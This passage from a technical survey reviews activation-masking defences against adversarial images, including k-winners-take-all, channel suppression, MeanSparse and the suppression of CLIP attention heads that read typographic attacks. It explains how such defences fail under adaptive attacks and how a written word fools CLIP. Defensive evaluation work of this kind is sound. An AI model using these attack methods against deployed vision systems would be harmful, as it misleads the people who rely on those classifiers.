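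| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The two pruning figures come from attacks that changed the images by different amounts, but the gap between them is much too large for that difference alone to explain, because the 2018 attack mostly failed with the larger changes too.

The last row is the most damaging result, because the same network with the usual rule and adversarial training reportedly reached 43.6 per cent robust accuracy. Adding k-winners-take-all seems to have removed nearly all of that robustness. If the zeroing prevents the attack used in adversarial training from finding adversarial images, the network never learns to classify them. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences.

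Xiao and colleagues had checked for obfuscated gradients by attacking their network with adversarial images made on other networks, including independently trained copies of their own. If these images had done more damage than direct attacks, that would have been a sign of obfuscated gradients, but they did less. Tramèr and colleagues answer that this check is weak. Two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random weights, and even the best transferred images usually succeed less than half of the time, so the test can hardly refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50 per cent.

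A defence can also fail even if its designers tried to attack it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, nearly all of whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and got round every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

### Channel-wise activation suppression

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, also let the image determine the mask, but they scale channels instead of zeroing them. They first compared valid and adversarial images in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18 and found that adversarial images often activate channels that valid images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training brought the size of the activations back towards normal but left many of the rarely used channels active.

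Channel-wise activation suppression (CAS) adds a small classifier inside the network. It averages each channel's map to one number, then computes a score for every class from these numbers, using a separate weight for each channel and class. CAS picks the class with the highest score and multiplies every channel by its weight for that class. If the small classifier's guess is "dog", this shrinks the channels that matter little for dogs. During training, CAS uses the weights for the true class instead. The true class isn't available after training, so a wrong guess means the channels are multiplied by the weights for the wrong class.

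CAS needs training, normally adversarial training. It raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.3 to 86.8 per cent. In the last block of layers, it raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.5 to 48.9 per cent, but in the second block it lowered that accuracy to 40.3 per cent and clean accuracy to 71.9 per cent. When Bai and colleagues trained the network with the small classifier but without the scaling, accuracy under PGD was 44.2 per cent, so the scaling accounts for the gain under this attack.

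They tested CAS with standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, at the end of training under the CW and AutoAttack attacks. CW works on the gap between the correct class's score and those of rival classes, and AutoAttack is the combined test described in the previous section.

| Training | CW, without CAS | CW, with CAS | AutoAttack, without CAS | AutoAttack, with CAS |
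|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.0 | 53.3 | 41.9 | 44.7 |
| TRADES | 50.9 | 67.2 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| MART | 49.4 | 63.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

The gains from CAS shrink from 4 to 16 points under CW to between 1 and 3 under AutoAttack. For the best version of each network saved during training, the AutoAttack gains are between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Bai and colleagues take the remaining gain as proof that the improvement is real. It may be, but the drop suggests that CAS mostly made CW less effective. CAS had a similar effect on an attack that only queries the network. With standard training, accuracy under this attack was 45.1 per cent without CAS and 83.3 with it, almost the same as on valid images.

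The same study re-tested the two zeroing defences. Against PGD, k-winners-take-all kept 50.7 per cent accuracy and stochastic activation pruning 46.4. Under attacks suited to each defence, accuracy fell to 16.7 and 20.0 per cent. Earlier re-evaluations found lower figures, perhaps because of different training and settings, such as keeping 10 per cent of activations instead of 20. CAS scored 53.2 and 56.5 per cent against the same two attacks, higher than its 48.9 under ordinary PGD. The attacks were evidently a poor match for CAS, so these scores are weak evidence of its robustness, though Bai and colleagues count them in its favour.

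### Defences that compute while the network runs

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine defences from a wider group that adjusts either the image or the network for each input, usually by running a small optimisation before giving an answer. The nine do not include the three in this section. None was significantly better than a good network without such adjustments, and four weakened the network they were protecting. They also took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image.

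One of the nine is close to neuron suppression. It corrects each layer's activations to bring them back towards normal, on the assumption that an adversarial image disturbs them more with each layer. Its designers reported 50 per cent robust accuracy with changes of up to 2 per pixel and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues built their own copy, which classified 34.5 per cent of images correctly when the attack targeted the undefended network and 5.6 per cent when it targeted the defence itself. The undefended network scored zero.

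Croce and colleagues call a defence static if the network's inputs and parameters stay fixed while it runs, and a fixed mask meets this definition. It does not disturb the gradient in the way that random and image-dependent zeroing do, so their failures do not carry over to it directly, but it has a simpler weakness.

### A fixed mask makes another network

Silencing a fixed set of neurons produces another network with the same layers as the original and slightly different weights. Silencing a neuron has the same effect on the next layer as setting its outgoing weights to zero, and scaling its output by 0.85 has the same effect as scaling those weights by 0.85.

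Because the mask adds no random draws or jumps, the gradient is as useful as before for finding the network's errors, and an attacker can search for them as in any other network. Dhillon and colleagues tried something similar, keeping only the largest weights in each layer and setting the rest to zero. With light pruning, the network did about as badly against adversarial images as the original, and they point out that the attacker can compute the pruned network's gradient. With heavy pruning, accuracy on valid images fell quickly.

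The claim is only that the attacker's search is no harder to carry out. The attacker may still fail, because some networks are harder to fool than others and a mask could happen to produce one of them. The defender has to run the search to find out.

Testing on adversarial images made for the unsuppressed network does not answer that question, because it measures only how well errors carry over from one network to another. The activation-correcting defence, for example, did far better on images made for the undefended network than under direct attack. A high score on transferred images is therefore not evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the mask, but a low score is evidence of weakness, because that attacker can use the same images. Selective dropout's failure to recover accuracy under DeepFool thus counts against it, even though nobody adapted the attack.

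A fixed mask is easier to test properly than the other defences in this section. Croce and colleagues note that RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, excludes networks that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input. A network with a fixed mask has none of these features, so a tester can apply AutoAttack to it directly, with the neurons already silenced.

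### Natural distortions and secret masks

Natural distortions such as fog, sensor noise and a scratched lens do not depend on the network's weights, so they do not adapt to a mask as an attacker could. The right test for them is a set of distorted images like those the system will meet, and an adaptive attack would be needlessly severe. Selective dropout's gains can count as evidence of robustness to distortions similar to those in its tests, but they provide little evidence that it would stop a person who wants to be mistaken for someone else.

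The reply is weaker when the defender faces an attacker and keeps the mask secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and query the network. If the attacker also has the weights and can repeat the ranking, the remaining secret is mainly how many neurons are suppressed, and a layer of 512 filters allows only 512 possibilities. Choosing 51 of the 512 at random would give more than 10⁷⁰ possible masks, but the defender would lose whatever benefit the ranking had.

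Stochastic activation pruning is a strong test of whether hiding the mask from the attacker protects a model, because it draws a new mask at every run and the attacker never learns which one. Accuracy under attack still fell to 0.1 per cent. The masks all tend to keep large activations, so they resemble one another, and an image that fools many of them will probably fool the next. More varied masks may not help, since Dhillon and colleagues found no additional robustness when they silenced neurons with equal probability while running the network, as ordinary dropout does in training.

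Secrecy helps more if the attacker cannot get the weights. Borkar and colleagues' repair units held up well when the perturbations came from a different defended network. But an attacker without the weights can still learn from queries, and designers often leave this out of their tests. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) criticises the original tests of k-winners-take-all for leaving out an attacker who has the training images and can query the network. Any claim that relies on a secret mask needs to be tested against such an attacker.

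## Masking neurons in models already trained against attacks

Masking can also strengthen a network that already resists attacks fairly well. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) rank neurons by how much they help the network recognise each class. They keep the top k for the class the input seems to belong to and silence the rest, often nine neurons in ten. Every network they defended had already gone through adversarial training. MeanSparse (2024), which is also added to such networks, flattens small variations in neurons' outputs without silencing any neurons.

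### Where an attack moves the activations

Kulkarni and Weng first ran a 50-step PGD attack on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When the attack succeeded, the activations of neurons important to the correct class fell by 33 per cent on average, and those of neurons important to the wrongly chosen class rose by 33 per cent. The activations of other neurons changed by less than 1 per cent on average.

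When the attack failed, the neurons for the correct class lost even more, 48 per cent on average. Losing support for the right answer therefore does not determine whether an attack succeeds, and the rise in support for a wrong one may matter more. Kulkarni and Weng concluded that a defence should block that rise. Masking neurons by sensitivity score could not do this reliably, because the score is high for neurons supporting either answer.

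### Two rankings

The leave-one-out ranking silences one neuron at a time and measures how much the score of a class drops:

importance of neuron j to class c = average of [s_c(x) − s_c⁽ʲ⁾(x)] over images x of class c

Here s_c is the network's score for class c, and s_c⁽ʲ⁾ is the same score with neuron j silenced. The ranking needs labelled valid images but no altered ones. Unlike the patent application's ranking, it also measures what a neuron contributes on valid inputs.

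In the four-node example from the first section, the score for class B can be treated as the negative of the score for class A. On the valid A image, nodes 1 and 2 matter most to class A, with importances of 1.0 and 0.5. On the valid B image, node 3 has an importance of 1.5 to class B. The other nodes all have negative importance to class B, the highest being node 2's at −0.1.

The second ranking uses CLIP, a model that links images with text. CLIP scores how well each training image matches each class name, and the method ranks neurons by how closely their responses to the same images agree with those scores. A neuron that is active mainly on images CLIP matches to "dog" ranks high for dogs. Ranking 512 neurons this way takes about 2 minutes, compared with 28 for leave-one-out. But the method measures association, so a neuron can rank high for a class without doing much to raise that class's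 score. Both rankings still gave gains with only a tenth of the training images.

### Two passes through the network

The software ranks the neurons once for each network, then handles every image as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the image and runs the intact network to get a provisional class.
2. It runs the original image through the network again, keeping only the top k neurons for the provisional class in one chosen layer. The answer from this pass is final.

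Strictly, step 1 produces a probability for each class, and the mask multiplies each neuron by the total probability of the classes that list it in their top k. Kulkarni and Weng divide the class scores by 0.01 before converting them to probabilities, so the leading class dominates. If two classes score 5.0 and 4.9, the gap of 0.1 becomes 10, and the leader gets more than 99.99 per cent of the probability. The mask values are then close to 0 or 1, but they still change smoothly with the scores, so an attacker can compute gradients through both passes.

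Channel-wise activation suppression also uses a guessed class to choose which channels to favour, and has the same weakness when the guess is wrong. The table shows the four-node network with k set to 2. Positive scores mean class A.

| Image | Intact network | First pass picks A (nodes 1 and 2 kept) | First pass picks B (nodes 2 and 3 kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid A | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Altered A | −0.37 (wrong) | 1.25 | −1.55 (wrong) |
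| Valid B | −0.9 | 0.4 (wrong) | −1.4 |

The mask corrects the altered image only if the first pass picks A, but the intact network picks B, so the mask removes node 1, the main evidence for the right answer, and the error grows. Kulkarni and Weng acknowledge this dependence and add the noise to reduce it. An adversarial image often lies just past the boundary between two classes, so random noise may move it back to the right side.

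The noise is a simplified form of randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image. Kulkarni and Weng use a single copy, with noise typically half the size of the largest change the attacker can make. Using more copies gave similar robustness gains but took longer and lowered clean accuracy more. Stronger noise increased robustness further but also lowered clean accuracy further.

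### How many neurons to keep, and in which layer

Kulkarni and Weng masked the 512-neuron last block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied k, the number of neurons kept, from 10 to 500. The gain in robust accuracy shrinks as k grows, which makes sense because a mask that keeps all 512 neurons does nothing. They warn that a k below 10 may lose too much information and reduce clean accuracy, although their curves start at 10. They chose k = 50 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and describe the method as fairly insensitive to k.

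They write that clean accuracy holds up to a k of 100 with the CLIP ranking and at least 400 with leave-one-out, and they attribute the difference to the quality of the rankings. But keeping more neurons brings the network closer to the original, so it's unclear why a larger k should lower clean accuracy.

ImageNet needs a larger k because many more classes share the neurons. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and keeps 50 of 512 neurons for each, so every class could almost have its own set. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Kulkarni and Weng keep 750 of 2,048 neurons, so each neuron is kept for about 366 classes on average. Masks for two dog breeds therefore have much in common and do less to separate the two breeds.

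Kulkarni and Weng also fixed k at 50 and moved the mask through the four blocks of the ResNet-18. Masking deeper blocks worked better, while masking earlier ones caused a large drop in clean accuracy that lowered robust accuracy too. They explain that the rest of the network depends on features extracted by the early layers. In the standard ResNet-18 design, the first block has 64 filters and the last has 512, so silencing 14 filters in the first block evidently does more harm than silencing 462 in the last. For this reason, they mask only the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, in their other experiments.

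An operator can choose k without running attacks. The ranking does not depend on k, and measuring clean accuracy takes about 2 minutes per value, compared with about 6 hours for robust accuracy. Kulkarni and Weng therefore search for k by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most about nine trials for 512 neurons. They look for a value that keeps clean accuracy close to the original network's. Such values usually also improve robustness.

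### Gains under AutoAttack and under nine attacks

Kulkarni and Weng report two robust accuracies. The first is measured with AutoAttack against the defended network. The second is a worst case that counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks. Three of these attacks target the defended network. The other six compute their changes on the original network and then apply them to the defended one, because an attacker who fools the first pass will probably fool the defence. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the CIFAR sets and up to 4 on ImageNet. The table gives average changes in percentage points relative to the undefended networks.

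| Images | Ranking | Under AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 networks) | Leave-one-out | +2.6 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| | CLIP | +2.9 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (3 networks) | Leave-one-out | +4.9 | +1.8 | slight drop |
| | CLIP | +2.6 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet (2 networks) | Leave-one-out | +2.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| | CLIP | +1.4 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

Kulkarni and Weng lead with gains of 2.6, 4.9 and 2.8 points, which are the leave-one-out results under AutoAttack. The worst-case gains are between a third and three-fifths as large, and are the better estimate for an attacker who knows of the defence. On ImageNet, a gain of 0.9 points means about 43 more correct answers in 5,000 test images. Unlike the fixed masks, this defence loses little accuracy on clean images, but with the CLIP ranking it loses more clean accuracy on ImageNet than it gains in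 the worst case.

One of the CIFAR-10 results can't be right as printed. Kulkarni and Weng report a worst-case accuracy of 57.88 per cent with leave-one-out for WideResNet-34-10, a wider network with 34 layers. In a separate table, one of the nine attacks alone reduces the same defended network to 57.32 per cent. Worst-case accuracy counts only images that survive all nine attacks, so it should be no higher than 57.32, and the gain on this network is at most 1.2 points instead of 1.76. The random noise differs from run to run, which might explain part of the gap. The correction lowers the average gain on CIFAR-10 from 1.5 points to 1.4.

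The defence takes twice as long as running the original network. Because it adds noise to the image, the second pass can't reuse the first pass's computation up to the masked layer. Kulkarni and Weng compared it with three other defences that work while the network runs, which take 2, 8 and 46 times as long as the original network. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these changed worst-case accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, while masking raised it by between 0.9 and 1.8 points, as printed in the paper.

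### Does the gain come from the ranking?

Kulkarni and Weng took the defence apart on the same WideResNet-34-10. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| Noise only, one pass | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| 50 random neurons per class, with noise | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| Leave-one-out, no noise | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
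| Leave-one-out, with noise | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |
| CLIP ranking, no noise | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| CLIP ranking, with noise | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |

The random masks provide the comparison missing from the VGG-16 experiment. They do not improve robustness, so the choice of neurons matters. But they also barely reduce clean accuracy, even though they silence 590 of 640 neurons. Clean accuracy can therefore stay steady without any gain in robustness, which limits the shortcut for choosing k. The operator still has to check the chosen k under attack.

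Without noise, masking gains 2 to 3 points under AutoAttack and nothing in the worst case. Changes computed on the original network fool the first pass, and the mask then keeps the neurons for the wrong class. With noise, a gain remains, but none of the nine attacks targets the noisy first pass alone. That pass is the "noise only" network in the table, which is as easy to fool as the original. An attacker could compute changes against it and apply them to the whole defence, much like the transferred attacks on the version without noise. If the second pass mostly repeats the first pass's answer, most of the gain would disappear.

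Other checks by Kulkarni and Weng are partly reassuring. Accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell below 1 per cent with and without the defence when they allowed changes of up to 32 per pixel, as it should if the attacks are working. Running AutoAttack with more steps and restarts cut the gain on that network from between 2.0 and 2.3 points to about 1.4 or 1.5, close to the CIFAR-10 average in the worst case.

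The strongest transferred attacks did more damage than direct attacks on the defended network, which was also a warning sign in the tests of stochastic activation pruning. One of the nine attacks, RayS, uses only the network's predictions. It cut the undefended ResNet-18's accuracy from 85.7 to 59.9 per cent but left the defended one at about 85, almost its clean accuracy. The noise probably disrupted its search, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

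### Networks without adversarial training

Kulkarni and Weng report no results for an ordinarily trained network, and their defence would probably do little for one. One such network on RobustBench has 94.8 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0 per cent robust accuracy. Unless the noise happened to correct it, the first pass would therefore pick the wrong class for almost every attacked image, and the mask would then strengthen the error. On an adversarially trained network, the first pass is still right for more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the mask can make some of those answers harder to change.

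Adversarial training also provides most of the protection. Without masking, the adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 classifies 56 per cent of attacked images correctly, and masking adds one or two percentage points.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse adds a step at the activation functions, which turn each neuron's total into its output. For each feature, the software first measures the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, the typical distance from the mean, on training images. It then replaces any value a close to the mean with the mean itself:

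output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α × σ, and a otherwise

A single setting, α (alpha), controls the width of the band. Suppose a feature has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and α is 0.2. Values from 2.8 to 3.2 all become 3.0, and a value of 3.3 passes unchanged. Setting α to zero leaves the original network unchanged, and a very large α would turn every feature into a constant, so the operator raises α only as far as clean accuracy allows. The designers argue that variations close to the mean contribute little to recognition, but an attacker can use them.

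Silencing sensitive neurons suits attacks that change a few neurons a lot, while MeanSparse suits attacks that change many neurons slightly. In the four-node example, a MeanSparse band narrow enough to preserve ordinary differences between images would not remove node 3's large rise, but silencing node 3 would. If an attack instead adds a tiny change to each of 10,000 neurons, as in the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, silencing a few neurons barely reduces the total, while MeanSparse could cancel many of the changes. MeanSparse also needs no ranking of neurons or altered images, and it never sets a useful feature to zero for every picture.

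The band also has a drawback for the defender. In the example, a change in input from 3.19 to 3.21 moves the output from 3.0 to 3.21, so a change at the edge of the band becomes about ten times larger. Inside the band the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so AutoAttack may overstate robustness, as it can for the defences that zero activations separately for each image.

### Positions on the leaderboards

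In early April 2026, networks with MeanSparse ranked second and seventh among 99 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and second on its CIFAR-100 list. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three adversarially trained networks before and after MeanSparse was added. The "best known" figure is the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack.

| Network and images | Clean, original | Clean, with MeanSparse | Best known, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known, with MeanSparse |
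|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 93.60 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 93.24 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 75.13 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 2.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Its designers reported the 72.08 per cent as a new record. The gain they reported on ImageNet, from 59.56 to 59.64 per cent, is too small to matter much.

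The lower figures in the last column come from an attack that replaces the operator with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients, which restores the signal that the flat band hides. All three networks then score 0.4 to 2.1 points below their originals, so MeanSparse seems to have made them slightly easier to fool, and its high rankings come from the original networks.

The same thing happened to SODEF, one of the three defences Kulkarni and Weng used for comparison. Its score on the CIFAR-10 list fell from 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack to 64.20 per cent when testers added attacks transferred from the network it was built on.

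Kulkarni and Weng's defence is on neither list, possibly because it uses random noise and RobustBench excludes networks that behave randomly. Their figures for undefended networks that also appear on the lists are within 0.05 points of the listed figures, so the starting points of their comparisons are sound. Their best worst-case result on CIFAR-10 is 59.4 per cent, 1.7 points above the network they started from and 14.3 below the leader, a much larger network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

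## Suppressing text-reading attention heads in CLIP

Kulkarni and Weng used CLIP to rank the neurons of other networks. CLIP has a weakness that attackers can exploit with a pen and a sticky note, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups tried to remove it by suppressing parts of the network.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on pictures and their captions so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, the software puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", runs the phrases through the text network, and picks the class whose list is closest to the picture's. Training on captions also teaches the image network to recognise written words.

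A typographic attack exploits this ability by placing a misleading word in the picture. In an example from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), CLIP classifies a cat overlaid with the word "Goose" as a goose. The attacker needs no computation or access to the network. The change is easy to see, unlike the perturbations in the previous sections, but it leaves the cat intact and would not fool a person.

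### Why the unit is an attention head

The image networks in these studies are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that the layers then update. They also add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. CLIP compares the final value of the class token with the text.

Each layer contains neurons, which process every token separately, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of the contents of all tokens and passes it on to that token. The word "Goose" covers only a few patches, so information about it can reach the class token only through the heads.

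In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where CLIP reads text in an image. They trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer to predict either the object in the picture or the word written on it. Object accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while word accuracy stayed low through the early layers, then climbed steeply in the second half of the network and ended above 99 per cent. Word accuracy rose after the attention heads had acted and tended to fall after the neurons had, so they chose to suppress heads.

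To suppress a head, the software moves the class token's attention away from the patches and onto the class token itself:

new weight on the class token = α

new weight on patch *j* = aⱼ × (1 − α) / (sum of the old weights on all patches)

Here aⱼ is the old weight on patch *j*, and α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the class token's attention weights are 0.2 on itself, 0.5 on a patch with lettering and 0.3 on a patch with the cat's ear. With α at 0.6, the weights become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With α at 1, they become 1, 0 and 0, so the head carries nothing from the picture to the class token. Liu and colleagues use α = 1. Hufe and colleagues vary α to show that these heads cause the errors, but their final defence sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero. In both cases the patches still exchange information with one another.

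### Dyslexify: adding heads until clean accuracy falls

Hufe and colleagues rank heads by the share of attention they give to text. They placed words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs and computed, for each head and photograph:

(class token's attention to patches with text) / (class token's attention to all patches)

A head's score is the sum of these shares over the photographs. In the example above, the share is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63. Unlike a sensitivity score, this score does not compare a valid image with its altered version. Its weakness is that a head attending mostly to the bottom of every picture would also score highly, because the text is always in the same place.

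The next step guards against such mistakes. The software goes down the ranked list and tries suppressing each head in addition to those it has already chosen:

1. If accuracy on pictures with misleading text does not improve, it skips the head.
2. If accuracy improves and the total loss on ordinary pictures is still under 1 percentage point, it adds the head to the mask.
3. It stops when a head would take the loss to 1 point or more, or after ten skips in a row.

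The operator therefore sets the acceptable loss, which determines the number of heads. The patent application left N to be tuned using a single figure that mixed valid and altered inputs, whereas this procedure measures the two separately. It requires labelled images of both kinds.

Hufe and colleagues tested the method on five CLIP models, from the small ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. "Attacked" pictures have the name of a wrong class written on them.

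| Model | Heads suppressed | Clean, original | Clean, suppressed | Attacked, original | Attacked, suppressed | Attacked, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

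Suppression recovered 60 to 73 per cent of the accuracy lost to the text, compared with 13 to 33 per cent for suppression alone in face recognition on MEDS and PaSC. The gains carried over to two collections of photographs of real objects with sticky notes on them, where accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. ViT-L lost only 0.2 points on ImageNet-100 but exceeded the 1-point limit on two other datasets, losing 1.7 points on aircraft photographs and 1.2 on food photographs.

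In a test on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions, adding misleading text to the images cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent. Suppressing the text-reading heads raised it to 81.4 per cent, and accuracy on the unaltered images rose slightly, to 84.4 per cent.

The last column of the table shows a much simpler defence, in which a program finds text in the picture and blurs it before CLIP runs. Blurring beat suppression on all five models, by 10.8 points on ViT-G, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong baseline, but note that it adds computation for every picture, while suppression adds none once the heads are known. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, also edit the picture instead of the network. Their program replaces the text most likely to affect the answer with two different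 irrelevant texts and checks whether the model's answers agree. It corrected 68 to 75 per cent of the errors and spoiled at most about 1 per cent of answers, without access to the model's internals.

### Two scores that need no class labels

A head can attend to a patch with text and still pass on something other than the word. Liu and colleagues therefore score heads by the information in their output. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they train a separate small encoder that rewrites the head's output as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They train the encoders on unlabelled photographs, without changing CLIP.

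The first score, the Clarity Score, measures how much the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another:

CS = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of these pictures

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors CLIP produces for two of the pictures, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A feature that responds to Siamese cats activates on similar pictures, so it scores high. A feature that responds to lettering activates on product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little else in common, so it scores low. A head's score is the average of its features' scores, and the method suppresses the heads with low scores.

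The second, the normalised Text Attribution Score, measures how much a feature depends on patches with text. Liu and colleagues shrink each picture slightly and write a word in a strip along one of its four sides, chosen at random, which makes it harder for a head to score highly just because it favours one part of the picture. They then compute each patch's contribution to the feature:

contribution of patch *j* = aⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ aₖgₖ)

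Here aⱼ is the attention weight on the patch, and gⱼ is how strongly the patch's content activates the feature. The sum is the average activation over all tokens, weighted by attention, so a patch has a positive contribution only if it activates the feature more than average. The score compares the average positive contribution of text patches, T, with that of the other patches, O:

nTAS = T / (T + O)

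If text patches contribute 0.6 on average and the others 0.2, the score is 0.75. High scores mark heads that carry text.

Neither score needs class labels, but the Clarity Score is partly circular because it uses CLIP itself to measure whether pictures are alike. CLIP rates unrelated pictures as similar when they carry the same word. Liu and colleagues tested this by scoring heads on pictures that carried words from a set of only five. The rank correlation between a head's score and the accuracy gained by suppressing that head alone fell from 0.61 to 0.17 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero on ViT-H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image network trained without text, avoided the problem. Because the defender chooses the pictures, an attacker can't exploit this weakness, but the defender does need to choose them carefully.

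### A threshold instead of a number

Liu and colleagues set a cutoff for each layer:

cutoff = mean of the layer's head scores + β × their standard deviation

For the Clarity Score, β (beta) is −1, and the software suppresses every head that scores below the cutoff. If a layer's scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.40. For the text score, β is positive, and the software suppresses heads that score above the cutoff. Liu and colleagues chose this value on a small synthetic sample of pictures with text.

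The number of heads then depends on how the scores are spread. The cutoff is relative to the layer, so it can pick out too many heads or too few. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one head in six falls below a cutoff at β = −1, whether the layer has many text-reading heads or none. The fixed share of filters in the face-recognition method had a similar drawback.

The next table gives average accuracy over five models, in per cent. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT consist largely of photographs of objects with misleading notes. ImageNet-100-Text-D contains 5,000 pictures to which an image-editing model added text in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that leaves the image network unchanged and learns an extra token to put before each class name. The last two rows are for the gated version described below.

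| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
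| Text score, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Suppressing the heads chosen by Clarity Score raises accuracy by 15 to 18 points on three of the attacked sets and by 37 points on Disentangling, and lowers clean accuracy by 1 point on average. Two of the sets are small. PAINT has 110 pictures, so one picture changes a model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and the Clarity Score's gain on ViT-L/14 there could be due to chance. The Clarity Score's advantage over Dyslexify varies by set. The two tie on PAINT, where Hufe and colleagues report an average of 72.2 per cent for Dyslexify, higher than either method's result in this comparison.

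Part of the gap on the other sets may come from which heads Dyslexify searched. Hufe and colleagues' head counts imply 12 heads per layer in every model, while Liu and colleagues describe layers with 16. If the search covered only 12 per layer, it missed some of the heads that respond most strongly to text, such as head 14 in layer 29 of ViT-H/14. The counts could also be an error in the table.

The choice of heads matters. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the Clarity Score's selection and from the same late layers. Depending on the model, suppressing these random sets changed accuracy on pictures with text by −5.1 to +7.9 points on average and reduced clean accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The dictionary matters less, since ranking the heads directly by their gradients, without a dictionary, predicted their actual effect about as well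 as the two scores did.

### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

The accuracy loss of up to 1 per cent on ordinary pictures reported in the abstract by Liu and colleagues is the average over the five models, not the maximum. On ViT-bigG/14, suppressing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score lowers accuracy by 2.9 points according to the main text and 3.3 according to the per-model table, apparently because the main text's figure comes from only half of the test pictures. The abstract compares the average loss with a gain of up to 46.9 points, the best result for a single model on a single dataset (ViT-H/14 on Disentangling).

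To reduce the cost, Liu and colleagues add a gate to each selected head. The software first runs clean pictures through the network and records the size of the head's contribution to the class token, φ (phi), along with its mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new picture, it suppresses the head only if:

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

If a head's output normally has a size of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and θ (theta) is 1, the software suppresses the head only when φ exceeds 4.8. The software uses each head's own activity to decide whether to suppress that head, whereas selective dropout relied on a separate detector for the whole network. The check adds only a small calculation per head, since the network has already computed most of the values required.

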